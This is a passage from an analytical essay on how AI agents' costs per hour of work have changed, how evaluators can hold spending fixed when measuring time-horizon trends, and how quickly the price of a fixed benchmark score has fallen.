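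The fourth measure, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, which limits how much extra spending can help. The lack of acceleration is therefore what one would expect if spending had driven the faster progress on the other measures. Epoch AI also suggests that developers haven't trained their models for such restricted conditions, and there was only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models.

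The timing also suggests that longer reasoning doesn't explain all of the acceleration. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI estimated that the ECI began rising faster in April 2024, five months before OpenAI released its first reasoning models, though that date is uncertain.

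## Are longer tasks being achieved at a rising cost per hour of work?

AI agents cost more per task as they take on longer tasks, but the best available evidence suggests that the cost per hour of work has stayed roughly the same. Hours are measured by how long the work would take a skilled person. The hourly cost rises only if the cost per task grows faster than the length of the task. For example, if an agent takes on tasks twice as long and its cost per task quadruples, the hourly cost doubles. If the hourly cost kept rising like this, agents would eventually cost more than people.

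### Ord's hourly costs

Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, an essay from December 2025, tries to measure this. It uses the following definition:

hourly cost = cost of a task at the model's 50% time horizon ÷ length of that horizon

Ord asked METR for the cost of running each model on its tasks. METR replied that the totals wouldn't help answer the question, because it gives agents enough tokens for their performance to plateau, and sometimes far more. So Ord used a chart that METR had published with its GPT-5 results. It plots time horizon against spending per task for several agents and for people, on logarithmic axes. The human line is almost straight, since an eight-hour task costs about eight times as much in wages as a one-hour task. The agents' curves rise and then level off.

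On such a chart, points with the same hourly cost lie on a straight line with a slope of 1, and lines for lower hourly costs are further to the left. For each agent, Ord drew the leftmost of these lines that touches the agent's curve. He calls the point of contact the sweet spot, because the agent's hourly cost is lowest there. The hourly cost falls up to that point, because 1% more spending lengthens the horizon by more than 1%, and rises beyond it, where the same increase lengthens the horizon by less than 1%.

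Ord also marked a saturation point on each curve to show roughly where the plateau begins. He placed it where the slope has fallen to a tenth of its value at the sweet spot, so 10% more spending lengthens the horizon by only 1%. He acknowledges that a tenth is arbitrary.

| | Lowest hourly cost | Hourly cost on longer tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | $0.40 | $13 at the start of its plateau |
| GPT-5 | not given | $13 at 45 minutes, $120 at 2 hours |
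| o3 | $40 | $350 at 1.5 hours, its full horizon |
| Human engineer | about $120 | about $120 |

*Figures that Ord read from METR's chart.*

Claude 3.5 Sonnet was as cheap as Grok 4 at its sweet spot. By these figures, raising GPT-5's horizon 2.7 times, from 45 minutes to two hours, raises the cost of a task about 25 times, from about $10 to $240. The elasticity of horizon with respect to cost is only 0.3. At two hours, GPT-5 costs as much as an engineer, and o3 at its full horizon costs almost three times as much, though both would still fail half the time.

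Models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs, both at their sweet spots and at their saturation points. Ord concluded that there was moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially. If so, METR's trend depends partly on growth in spending that can't last, and practical use of agents will fall further behind the trend.

Ord acknowledges weaknesses in his essay. METR had estimated the prices of o3 and GPT-5 from those of o1, an expensive older model, so he suspected that their true costs were several times lower. A later METR chart that uses tokens instead of dollars supports this suspicion, because it shows a smaller gap between OpenAI's models and the others. Some curves also jump just before the budget runs out, as they do in METR's token plots. Ord had only a few models, calculated no correlation coefficients and didn't plot hourly cost against release date.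 He therefore inferred the change over time by comparing short and long horizons.

Ord was more cautious two months later in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), an online discussion with readers. He wrote that METR's limited data had given him only "weak evidence of a noisy trend". He still expected METR's horizons to keep rising partly because of higher inference spending.

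### Larger tasks or a larger share of human cost?

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research replied to Ord in February 2026, arguing that spending per task can rise for two reasons. An agent may be doing larger tasks, which would also cost more if a person did them, or it may be spending more relative to what a person would cost for the same task. Greenblatt argues that only the second makes AI less competitive with people, and uses "inference scaling" only for gains that come from it.

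Suppose an old agent costs $4 per hour on tasks of up to one hour, and a new agent costs $4 per hour on tasks of up to eight hours. The cost of the longest task has risen from $4 to $32, but the hourly cost hasn't changed, and another gain of the same kind wouldn't change it either. Now suppose instead that the new agent can reach eight hours only at $60 per hour. If engineers cost $120 per hour, one more doubling of the agent's hourly cost would make it as expensive as an engineer.

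Greenblatt expects each model's curve to start well to the left of the human line and parallel to it, with tasks twice as long costing about twice as much. Near the limit of the model's ability, the curve bends and further gains become expensive. A better model's straight section is longer and slightly further to the left. Where answers are easy to check, Greenblatt thinks eight times the compute may double the horizon over a wide range. That is an elasticity of one third, close to the 0.3 implied by Ord's figures for GPT-5.

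Greenblatt acknowledges that the post's charts use invented data, so they illustrate the distinction but aren't evidence of which kind of increase has occurred. Greenblatt suspected that most progress in 2025 came from models doing larger tasks at the same share of human cost. A likely exception was the gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which probably depended on spending much more on computing relative to human cost.

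Ord responded in a comment on a forum copy of Redwood Research's post. He thought Greenblatt was right to separate harmless inference scaling from the problematic kind, but wasn't sure the post had found the right dividing line. On METR's chart, some curves began with a slope of about 5, so the horizon at first grew much faster than spending. The curves for o1, o3 and GPT-5 also crossed, which means the newer models weren't cheaper at every task length.

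Ord added that hourly costs at the sweet spot and the saturation point can rise even when a new model beats the old one at every budget. The claim holds for the saturation point. Suppose an old model levels off at one hour for $10, while a new one reaches two hours for $10 and levels off at eight hours for $160. The new model is better, but an hour of work at its saturation point costs $20, compared with $10 for the old model.

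The lowest hourly cost can't rise if the newer model is better at every budget. At the budget where the older model's hourly cost is lowest, the newer model does longer tasks for the same money, so its own lowest hourly cost must be at least as low. If the lowest hourly cost does rise from one model to the next, the newer model must be worse at some small budget, and a buyer with short tasks could keep using the older one.

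Greenblatt replied that METR calculated its curves by cutting runs short, so they don't show the best performance available at each price. This method makes an agent that leaves work until late in a run, as GPT-5 did, look too weak at small budgets. Ord agreed. The problem weakens his estimates of the sweet spots and his point about crossing curves, since both depend on the low-budget part of the chart.

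### Redwood's cost ratios

On March 27, 2026, Redwood Research published a reanalysis of METR's data that tests Greenblatt's suspicion. It uses the cost ratio, which it defines as follows:

cost ratio = AI's cost on an average run that solves the task ÷ human cost of the same task

The reanalysis calculates the median cost ratio for each model's successful runs on tasks 0.79 to 1.29 times as long as its 50% time horizon. The ratio was about 3% for current frontier models and had not increased as horizons grew. At an engineer's rate of $120 per hour, 3% is $3.60 per hour of work.

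The cost of a task can grow rapidly even if the cost per hour of work stays flat. If the time horizon doubles every 3.2 months and the cost per hour stays flat, the cost of a task at the horizon grows about 13-fold in a year, as fast as the horizon itself.

Redwood also compared short and long tasks that the same models had completed, and the ratio fell as tasks got longer. It should have risen if unusually expensive successes on long tasks had been pushing the horizon up, which suggests that they weren't. The fall doesn't mean that agents are more efficient at long tasks, because they succeed at few of them and probably at the cheapest ones.

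The most useful result for forecasters is the affordable time horizon. This is the longest task that an agent has at least a 50% chance of completing without spending more than a set share of the human cost. Redwood estimated it from two logistic curves:

chance of an affordable success = chance of success × chance that a successful run stays under the cap

The first curve falls as tasks get longer, while the second rises because the long tasks that agents completed were relatively cheap. A single S-shaped curve couldn't fit both.

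For example, if 80% of successful runs stay under the cap, the agent must succeed on 62.5% of its attempts to have a 50% chance of succeeding within the cap. With the slope of 0.86 from the first section's example, it reaches that success rate on tasks 55% as long as its ordinary horizon. If the cap shortened every model's horizon by this factor, the doubling time would stay the same.

Redwood's results are close to that pattern. For models released since 2024, the time horizon doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months, whether spending was unlimited or capped at a quarter, an eighth or 1/32 of human cost. At 80% reliability, the range was 2.8 to 3.1 months. These differences are small but not negligible. After two years, a horizon that doubles every 3.0 months would be about 1.7 times as long as one that started equal and doubles every 3.3 months.

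The strictest caps removed some models from the comparison, so fewer points support those trends. Excluding them isn't a serious problem when estimating what the best affordable model can do, because a buyer can also avoid expensive models, but it would be a problem when judging whether the typical new model is getting more expensive.

These caps rise in dollars as tasks get longer. At $120 per hour, 1/32 of the human cost is $3.75 for a one-hour task and $150 for a task of one working week. The result is therefore about progress at a fixed share of human cost, not at a fixed dollar budget.

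### Why are Ord's figures so much higher?

Redwood mainly objects that Ord divided the budget needed for longer tasks by the length of much shorter ones. A 50% time horizon comes from a curve fitted to all the results, so successes on tasks much longer than the horizon also affect it. A model therefore needs a budget per task large enough for those longer tasks to reach its full horizon.

The following invented agent spends exactly $2 per human hour on every task, and attempts equal numbers of tasks at each length.

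| | $8 budget per task | $32 budget per task |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 1-hour tasks | 80% | 80% |
| Success on 4-hour tasks | 50% | 50% |
| Success on 16-hour tasks | 0% | 20% |
| Fitted 50% horizon | 3 hours | 4 hours |

*Invented data. The last row comes from fitting METR's logistic curve to each column.*

A budget of $8 is enough for every four-hour task that the agent can do, but the fitted horizon reaches four hours only when the budget rises to $32, which is enough for the 16-hour tasks. Dividing $32 by four hours gives $8 per hour, four times the $2 per hour that the agent spends.

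GPT-5 shows the same problem in METR's data. In Redwood's reanalysis, GPT-5's successful runs on one- to two-hour tasks had a median cost of $1.29, yet it needed a budget of more than $10 per task to reach a horizon in that range. Ord's method in effect divides the price of a four-hour task by a horizon of 1.6 hours, which inflates the hourly cost by a factor of 2.5. The total overestimate is at least sevenfold, mostly because the budget must also cover runs that cost more than the median.

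When Redwood applied a version of Ord's method to its own data, it got hourly costs of $5 to $59, which were 9 to 64 times the median cost of successful runs near each model's horizon. An error that varies this much between models could create or hide a trend. Even $59 is well below the $120 and $350 that Ord found for GPT-5 and o3, probably because the two analyses used different token prices.

This objection seems right to me as a criticism of Ord's hourly rates. His figures are better understood as the spending limit a tester must set to reproduce a horizon, divided by that horizon. Evaluators can use them to estimate what the most expensive runs could cost, but the average run will cost much less.

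### How reliable is the 3% figure?

The 3% covers only successful runs, but someone who uses an agent also pays for the failures. Irregular's cost per success includes both. At a 50% success rate, there is one failure for each success. If every run costs 3% of the human price, the user pays 6% per success. If failures cost five times as much as successes, because stuck agents keep working, the user pays 18% per success.

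Redwood also calculated the ratios with failed attempts included. The medians rose for o1-preview, o1 and o3, which spent heavily on tasks they couldn't do, but hardly changed for most other models. There was still no upward trend. Failed runs are hard to interpret because nobody knows how much more spending, if any, would have made them succeed.

A median can also be low when a few runs are expensive. If nine runs each cost 3% of the human price and a tenth run costs 40%, the median is still 3% but the average is 6.7%. But Redwood reports that the average hourly cost of successful runs near the horizon was also far below the figures from Ord's method.

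Redwood argues that companies can retry after a failure and still save money. This works only if a second attempt has a reasonable chance of succeeding. GPT-5 failed every time on about a third of METR's tasks near its horizon, and retrying those would only add to the cost. Someone must also notice the failure. If checking an attempt takes a tenth of the time needed to do the task, and each success requires two attempts, checking alone costs 20% of what it would cost to have a human do the task, which is much more than the AI costs. Automatic tests nearly eliminate this expense on tasks that have them.

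The token prices are also rough. METR's data include only total token counts for most runs, so Redwood multiplied each total by the average of the model's input and output prices. This method treats half the tokens as output, so it would give $12.30 for the $4.50 run in the first section's example. Redwood also used prices from OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many models, and these were sometimes twice the developer's own price. Both choices tend to make AI look too expensive. Redwood compared its estimates with the exact costs METR had recorded for a few tasks and found the estimates reasonable.

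Differences between scaffolds cast more doubt on the flat trend. METR didn't run every model with the same software, and Redwood found no data that would let it correct for this. Redwood argues that scaffolds would have to change costs many times over to affect the conclusion, but Desai and colleagues found that the median GPT-5.5 run used 12 times as many tokens in one scaffold as in another. A switch from an expensive scaffold to a cheap one could therefore hide a real rise in cost.

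Few tasks lie near any one model's horizon. According to *How to game the METR plot*, a critique of the time-horizon trend, METR's original suite had only 14 tasks that took people between one and four hours. If these were evenly spread on a logarithmic scale, about five would fall within Redwood's range for a given model. METR's newer suite is larger, and Redwood found the same pattern when it made the range wider or narrower. METR's horizon estimates are also uncertain by about a factor of two in each direction, and so is any hourly cost calculated by dividing a bill by the horizon.

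The 3% ratio could easily be several times too high or too low. But it would have to be about 33 times too low for AI to cost as much as a person, and some of the errors probably make it too high. It is less certain that the ratio isn't rising, because differences in scaffolds and prices could hide a twofold or threefold increase.

### Other evidence on cost

METR's impression in 2025 was closer to Redwood's result than to Ord's. In the AXRP interview, recorded that September, Rein estimated that even a run limited to 8 million tokens was at least ten times cheaper than paying an expert to do one of the longer tasks. He didn't have exact figures and said caching made them harder to calculate. He also expected very long tasks to become expensive eventually, as models learned to make better use of extra compute.

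*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) reports similar figures across several occupations. Human workers charged an average of $24.79 per task, while agents built on GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 cost $0.94 and $2.39, or about 4% and 10% as much. These averages cover all tasks, whether or not the agents did them well, so acceptable work from the agents would cost more.

MirrorCode covers a newer model and a much longer task. Claude Opus 4.7 spent $251 rebuilding a program that Epoch AI thinks would take an engineer 2 to 17 weeks. With 40-hour weeks, that is $0.37 to $3.14 per human hour, or 0.3% to 2.6% of an engineer's $120 an hour. This is only one example, and a favourable one because the agent could test its work constantly, but it is hard to reconcile with a rapid rise in hourly costs between 2025 and 2026.

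Costs look very different when the task is to improve something that experts have long worked on. In July 2026, METR introduced the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a person produce the same improvement. The agent achieves more than the person on smaller budgets and less on larger ones. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become...* reports the first results, which come from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible.

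METR estimated that contestants needed about 16 hours of work for each 1% reduction in training time, much of it spent on ideas that failed. At $150 per hour, that work costs roughly $2,500. Six AI models, each given up to $10,000 for inference and experiments, then tried to improve an entry that people had already heavily optimized. Their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 produced no gains that survived verification, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 produced gains of about 1% and 1.5%.

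At the human rate, a 1.5% improvement would cost about $3,750. If Opus 4.8 used its whole budget, it cost 2.7 times as much as a person for the same improvement, whereas the ratio in Redwood's analysis was 3%. METR considers the human figure very uncertain. The model's cost also includes experiments, which can cost far more than its tokens, and the agents started after the easy improvements had been made.

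The two results are consistent if agents are cheap on tasks within their ability and quickly become expensive beyond it, much as Greenblatt expected. Buyers can often avoid the high costs by giving agents only the work they do cheaply. In its July note, METR suggests measuring an agent's value by the largest saving it offers at any budget, where the saving is the human cost of matching the agent's result minus what was spent on the agent. Even on Ord's high figures, GPT-5 would save about $80 on a 45-minute task but nothing on a two-hour one.

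Companies may accept a rising hourly cost if longer tasks are worth more per hour or if speed matters. In the discussion with Tremlett and Ord, Ben West, who co-led METR's original study, questioned the assumption that a task twice as long is worth exactly twice as much. Prices also fall after a model's release. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* notes that every model in Ord's comparison was state of the art when it came out, so his analysis leaves out how much cheaper the same ability later becomes. A high hourly cost at release may therefore delay widespread use without preventing it.

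## What happens if a forecast holds spending fixed?

A fixed-cost trend shows how much more AI can do each year for someone whose budget stays the same. The tester gives every model the same budget per task, so growing budgets can't make the trend steeper. The forecaster still has to choose the budget's size and unit, and both choices can change the forecast considerably.

### Why limit spending at all?

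If testers don't limit spending, a developer can set a record by spending more. In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) warn that pursuing accuracy alone can lead to unlimited spending, because an agent can keep trying until its answer passes the available checks. They cite AlphaCode, a system for programming contests, whose success rate rose from almost zero to over 15% with 1,000 retries and over 30% with a million.

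They also compared agents on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. Three published agents used elaborate methods to fix failed code, such as debugging it or searching through alternative solutions. The researchers' own method called a model up to five times, making its output a little more random after each failure. It was about as accurate as the best of the three. Two of those agents cost over 50% more than the researchers' method, and the third cost over 50 times more.

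Kapoor and colleagues conclude that tests should control for cost even when expense is not a concern, because otherwise researchers can't tell whether a higher score comes from a better design or from more attempts. They acknowledge that the elaborate methods may still help on problems harder than HumanEval's.

A fixed budget also matches the position of most buyers. *Beyond Success Rate* argues that security teams need to know how much ability a dollar buys. With a cap of $2.10 per task, the cheap model DeepSeek v4 Flash solved 86% of the offensive tasks in Cybench, compared with 76% for Claude Opus 4.8. A buyer with that budget would do better with DeepSeek, even though it took about six times as many actions per task.

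### Tokens, dollars, wages or the plateau

A tester can fix spending in tokens, in dollars or as a share of what a person would charge for the same work. A tester can also follow METR and test each model at its plateau, but this lets spending rise if newer models plateau later.

Kapoor and colleagues argue that the right unit for measuring spending depends on who is asking. Researchers who want to know whether models have improved should avoid dollars, because prices change after the test and large providers may have lower costs. A company choosing a product needs dollars, because price is part of its decision. They recommend publishing the number of tokens read and written alongside the cost, so anyone can recalculate it at current prices.

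Measuring spending in tokens rather than dollars can change which models look best. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl et al., 2025) tested nine models on tasks such as coding, web browsing and customer service. Claude Opus 4.1 was among the best choices for its token use on three of eight benchmarks, but for its cost on only one. Its input tokens cost 12 times as much as GPT-5's.

A forecast that fixes spending in dollars also has to specify which date's prices it uses. The same study notes that the price of o3 fell by 80% after its release, so $10 then bought five times as many tokens. With an elasticity of 0.5, that would make o3's time horizon about 2.2 times as long. Using today's prices for every model raises the scores of older models that have become cheaper, which makes the trend look flatter. To forecast what buyers will get from new models when they come out, forecasters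 should use release prices.

This invented example shows how far the trends can diverge. This year's best model has a one-hour horizon with 10 million tokens, which cost $10. An engineer would charge $100 for an hour's work, so the model costs 10% as much. Over the next year, the horizon at a fixed number of tokens quadruples and the price of a token falls by three quarters. The elasticity stays at 0.5.

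With $10, the agent can now use four times as many tokens, which lengthens its horizon by a further factor of two:

extra growth at fixed dollars = (fall in token price)ᵉ = 4^0.5 = 2

A budget fixed at 10% of human cost grows with the task. It allows $10 for each hour of human work, which now buys 40 million tokens. A longer task brings a larger budget, and that budget in turn lets the agent do a longer task. The new horizon L, in hours, is the length at which the two match:

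L = 4 × (4 × L)^0.5, so L = 64

| What stays fixed | Budget a year later | Horizon a year later | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million tokens | 10 million tokens ($2.50) | 4 hours | 6 months |
| $10 | 40 million tokens ($10) | 8 hours | 4 months |
| 10% of human cost | 2.56 billion tokens ($640) | 64 hours | 2 months |

*Invented data. All three budgets start with a one-hour horizon.*

The 64-hour figure holds only if the elasticity stays at 0.5 while the token budget grows 256-fold. If extra tokens stopped helping at 100 million, the horizon couldn't exceed about 13 hours, which the agent would reach for $25, far below the $126 that the 10% rule would allow. A year earlier, the plateau horizon would have been about 3 hours, so a trend based on plateaus would show the same fourfold growth as one based on a fixed token budget. This may be why caps tied to human cost hardly changed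 the trend in Redwood Research's data, where most successful runs cost less than the caps.

### What a low cap hides

A trend measured at a small budget can badly underestimate what a well-funded user could do. McFadyen and colleagues point out that both ends of the score–cost curve matter for safety. Low-budget results show what people with few resources could do with a model, and high-budget results show what a wealthy organisation could do. A government worried about both groups needs a separate trend for each, because an average of the two would not describe either group.

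A fixed token budget also becomes less realistic as the forecast reaches longer tasks. AISI's frontier horizon is about 2 hours at 2.5 million tokens, or 1.25 million tokens per hour of human work. If the horizon grew to a working month of 167 hours at the same budget, the agent would have only about 15,000 tokens per hour, including everything it reread, and would have to use them about 83 times as efficiently.

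At AISI's earlier doubling time of 4.7 months, the trend would reach that point in two and a half years. The largest saving McFadyen and colleagues found was 75% fewer output tokens per solved task, between models released about a year apart. Even if that pace continued and applied to all tokens, an 83-fold saving would take more than three years. A trend at a small token budget should therefore slow down on long tasks, even if models keep improving quickly at larger budgets. A fixed dollar budget has less of this problem as long as tokens keep getting cheaper.

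### What a high cap costs

Raising the cap makes testing more expensive. AISI's runs of up to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average, so five runs on each of 71 short cyber exercises would cost about $3,550 per model. A government institute can afford that, but some tests cost much more. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* didn't run Opus 4.1 on one web-browsing benchmark because of the expected cost of about $20,000.

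Testers can save some of this money by stopping early. AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces optstop, a free tool that continues testing where results are uncertain and stops where estimates are precise or stable enough. This should reduce the number of repeated runs, but a single very long run would still be expensive.

A high token cap can also make a test too easy, which is partly why AISI chose a low one. AISI caps its cyber time horizon tests at 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable over time. Without the cap, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon, because the fitted curve needs some failures on long tasks. AISI acknowledges that its simple scaffold and the cap artificially lower success rates.

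Capping tokens is a reasonable way to keep an old test useful, but it changes what the test measures. Two models that could both solve every task with 50 million tokens may get different scores at 2.5 million only because one needs fewer tokens. The solution is also temporary, since Claude Mythos Preview solved all of AISI's longest tasks even with the cap. AISI is developing harder tasks, along with simulated networks that have active defences.

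A larger budget doesn't always raise scores. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, higher reasoning effort gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested three leading models on bookkeeping tasks, and all three scored slightly higher with a limit of 5 million tokens than with no limit. The researchers suggest that a visible budget pushes a model to settle on an answer, whereas a model with no limit can keep working past its best one.

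### When models swap places

Two models can change rank when the budget changes. Benchek and colleagues gave five models budgets from $1 to $50 per task and measured the share of grading criteria each met.

| Budget per task | Claude Fable 5 | Muse Spark 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 11.8% | 47.2% |
| $50 | 55.2% | 51.9% |

*Scores from Benchek and colleagues.*

Fable's tokens are expensive, so a $1 budget runs out quickly, and Fable scored zero on 39% of tasks at that budget. At $50, it led Muse Spark by about three points but spent an average of $32.36 per run, compared with Muse Spark's $5.25. A trend line usually includes only the models that led when they were released, so the trend lines for $1 and $50 could include different models. Their slopes would then partly reflect different companies' pricing decisions.

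The dollar caps in this test are approximate because the researchers converted them into token limits by assuming that 90% of tokens are input and 10% are output. On the long software projects in SWE-Marathon, output made up about 0.5% of the tokens. At the first section's example prices of $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, an agent with that mix would reach a $1 cap after spending 73 cents. Caching would lower the real bill further.

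Guedes de Souza and Panisson (2026), in *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them*, found similar swaps in rank when they tested four open models at limits from 64 to 4,096 tokens per answer. On school mathematics problems, Llama 3.3 70B led GPT-OSS 20B by 62% to 49% at 256 tokens, but at 4,096 tokens GPT-OSS scored 95%, the highest of the four models.

Some of these swaps only show which model gives shorter answers, because an answer cut off by the token limit counts as wrong. On the science benchmark GPQA, the smallest model led at 512 tokens with 21%, which is below the 25% or so expected from guessing randomly among the usual four options. Results at such tight limits reveal little about agents that use millions of tokens.

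MIRI finds that models trained with more compute score higher at any inference budget, and that a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs roughly 25 times as much inference compute to match them. Large advances in training should therefore usually appear in a trend measured at a fixed number of tokens, whatever number the tester chooses. Models are more likely to swap places in the ranking when the budget is fixed in dollars, because larger models tend to cost more per token.

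### What do evaluators propose?

McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing models at a wide range of matched budgets, which would also show whether the leading model changes with the budget. They want testers who can't match budgets to account explicitly for the difference.

AISI is working on a rule for how far the range must extend. A "minimum informative budget" would be large enough that the set of tasks a model can solve has stopped growing. AISI wants to find this point by raising the budget and checking whether the model solves anything new. Suppose a model can solve 40 tasks with 5 million tokens, 52 with 20 million, and 53 with either 50 million or 100 million. Its minimum informative budget is then between 20 million and 50 million tokens. If it could instead solve 60 tasks with 100 million, the tester would have to test a larger budget or report the result as a lower bound.

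This budget will differ between models, so giving each model its own minimum would let spending rise from one generation to the next. For a trend, it would be better to give every model the largest minimum among those compared. Older models would gain little from the extra tokens, and the newest would have enough. When a later model needs more, the tester would have to rerun the older ones or show that their scores had already plateaued.

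In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a talk at the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, AI researcher Noam Brown proposes evaluating models by their whole curve of performance against compute, arguing that a single number obscures trends in both capability and safety. Published curves would let readers choose a budget and draw the trend at that fixed cost, instead of relying on the tester's choice. Brown also wants preparedness frameworks, the rules developers use to decide which safeguards a model needs, to account for realistic high spending.

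### Which forecasts can use a fixed-cost trend?

A fixed-cost trend suits questions that specify what someone can spend, as long as the trend uses the same kind of budget.

| Forecasting question | What to hold fixed |
|---|---|
| Will models solve more of these tasks with the same amount of reading and writing? | Tokens |
| What will a company get for $10 per task in December 2027? | Dollars, at prices on that date |
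| When will an agent do a week-long task for a tenth of an engineer's pay? | Share of human cost |
| What could a well-funded attacker do with next year's models? | A high budget, at or near the plateau |

A forecast that holds spending fixed is a poor guide to when any AI will first complete a month-long project, because someone may spend far more than the forecast assumes. It also can't predict a benchmark record unless the rules cap spending, since the record depends on how much developers decide to spend. In both cases, the forecaster needs a separate estimate of future budgets. To predict when a particular level of performance will become cheap enough to use widely, the forecaster should hold performance fixed and track its price.

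## What happens if a forecast holds performance fixed and follows its price?

A fixed-performance trend shows how quickly a given level of AI performance gets cheaper. The forecaster picks a benchmark score, finds the cheapest model that reaches it at each date, and fits a line to the logarithm of the price. The most recent large estimate, from *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), is that the cost of a fixed score has fallen about 47% per quarter, or 13-fold per year, since 2023. Other estimates range from less than twofold to 900-fold per year, largely because researchers have measured different prices.

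### Building the trend

Cottier, Snodin and colleagues at Epoch AI (2025) used this method in *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks*. They went through models in order of release and kept each one that reached the chosen score at a lower price than any earlier model had. The table shows the six models they kept for GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions.

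| Model | Date | Score | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 33% | $37.50 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023 | 50% | $15.00 |
| Mistral Large | February 2024 | 36% | $6.00 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 33% | $0.50 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | May 2024 | 39% | $0.13 |
| Phi 4 | December 2024 | 53% | $0.12 |

*Figures from Cottier and colleagues. Each price gives the input price three times the weight of the output price.*

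The line through these points falls 40-fold per year. Using only the first and last prices gives about 27-fold per year, because the fitted line starts above GPT-4's actual price and ends below Phi 4's. The price fell unevenly, dropping by a factor of 115 in the six months to May 2024 and then hardly moving for the rest of the year.

Cottier and colleagues repeated this for many scores on six benchmarks, and fitted a line wherever they had at least four models. The price fell 9-fold to 900-fold per year, with a median of 50-fold. When they used only data from January 2024 onward, the median rose to 200-fold. They wrote that the fastest falls were recent and might not last.

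### Price per token and price per task

The prices in the table are for tokens, but the cost of a task also depends on how many tokens the model uses. If the price of a token falls by three quarters and a newer model uses six times as many tokens, the task costs 50% more. Cottier and colleagues left out reasoning models for this reason. For the models they did include, token prices and the cost of running a benchmark fell at broadly similar rates. In the case with the largest gap, token prices fell 400-fold per year and the cost of running the benchmark fell 200-fold.

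The difference between the price per token and the cost of a run matters much more for reasoning models. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) reports that reasoning tokens made up a median of 94.7% of the cost of runs with reasoning turned on. A price list doesn't show how many of these tokens a model will write.

Token prices can mislead in either direction. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath. By December, GPT-5.2 needed only 5 million, according to Epoch AI. Token use fell almost ninefold, but the cost fell only about threefold because each of GPT-5.2's tokens was more expensive. A chart of token prices would therefore have shown a rise while the cost of reaching that score fell.

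In *Razavi-Bench* (2026), a test of reasoning about analog circuits, the cost of a fully correct answer to individual questions has risen, because answers grew longer faster than tokens got cheaper. Across the questions that both older and recent models had answered correctly, the median cost of a correct answer still fell from 5.2 cents to 3.9 cents, because cheaper models had begun to get them right. The cost of reaching a given overall score fell much more sharply. A forecaster who tracks the cost of a typical correct answer will therefore find much slower progress than one who tracks the cost of the cheapest model that reaches a given score.

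### How fast has the cost of a fixed score fallen?

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) estimated the cost of running whole benchmarks. They multiplied token counts from Epoch AI's test runs by the lowest price available at each date, which they found in archived copies of a price-comparison site. Their data run from April 2024 to November 2025 and include 138 prices for 93 models on GPQA Diamond.

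They didn't follow one score at a time. Instead, they fitted a single equation to all the models on a benchmark:

log(cost of running the benchmark) = a + b × logit(score) + c × time

The logit, ln(score ÷ (1 − score)), stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where each extra point is harder to gain. The coefficient c is the change in cost over time at a given score. The main estimates use only "best-value" models, those that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost.

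| Benchmark | Best-value models (90% interval) | Best-value open-weight models | All models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 5.3 (2.4–11.5) | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| OTIS Mock AIME (mathematics) | 11.7 (5.3–25.9) | 4.7 | 7.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 4.7 (0.7–32.2) | too few models | 1.6 |

*Each figure is the factor by which the cost of a fixed score fell in a year, from Gundlach and colleagues. Open-weight models are those that anyone can download and run.*

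Gundlach and colleagues summarize this as a 5- to 10-fold fall per year. They give three reasons why it is so much slower than the earlier study's median of 50-fold: they counted the extra tokens that newer models use, covered a later period, and included many more models.

Roodman's estimate, a 13-fold fall in price per year, is a little above this range and covers a longer period. At that rate, a job that costs $100 today would cost about $7.70 in a year and 59 cents in two. Roodman finds that electricity, computing, batteries and DNA sequencing never got cheaper this quickly. The estimate is based on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games such as chess, so it may not apply to agents that work on software for hours. The best evidence on software is in the last row of the table, where the estimate is based on 13 data points and is compatible with no fall in price.

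Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a much slower fall. Zhu estimated what models of equal capability cost at different dates, using 21,024 posted prices from January 2025 to July 2026 and a capability scale based on 4,605 benchmark scores. At equal capability, the price per token fell by a factor of about 1.7 per year (95% interval 1.1 to 2.4), or 0.51 in natural logarithms. Zhu could not establish any fall in the price of completed tasks from the data.

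Much of the gap between Zhu and Roodman probably comes from which models they followed. Roodman tracked the cheapest way to reach a score, while Zhu's index covers models on sale generally, including many that are poor value. This choice makes a large difference in Gundlach and colleagues' data on open-weight models, where the cost of a fixed GPQA Diamond score fell 4.6-fold per year for the best-value models but only 1.2-fold for all models.

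Buyers therefore have to switch models to benefit from the fast trend. Zhu found that prices for models that stayed on sale fell by only about 7% per year. Cuts like the 80% reduction for o3 are rare. Gundlach and colleagues found only one case in their data where a company changed the price of an existing proprietary model.

### Hardware, competition and better algorithms

A forecaster who extends a price trend needs to know what caused it, because a fall in profit margins must eventually stop, while technical progress might continue. Gundlach and colleagues split the fall in price into three parts.

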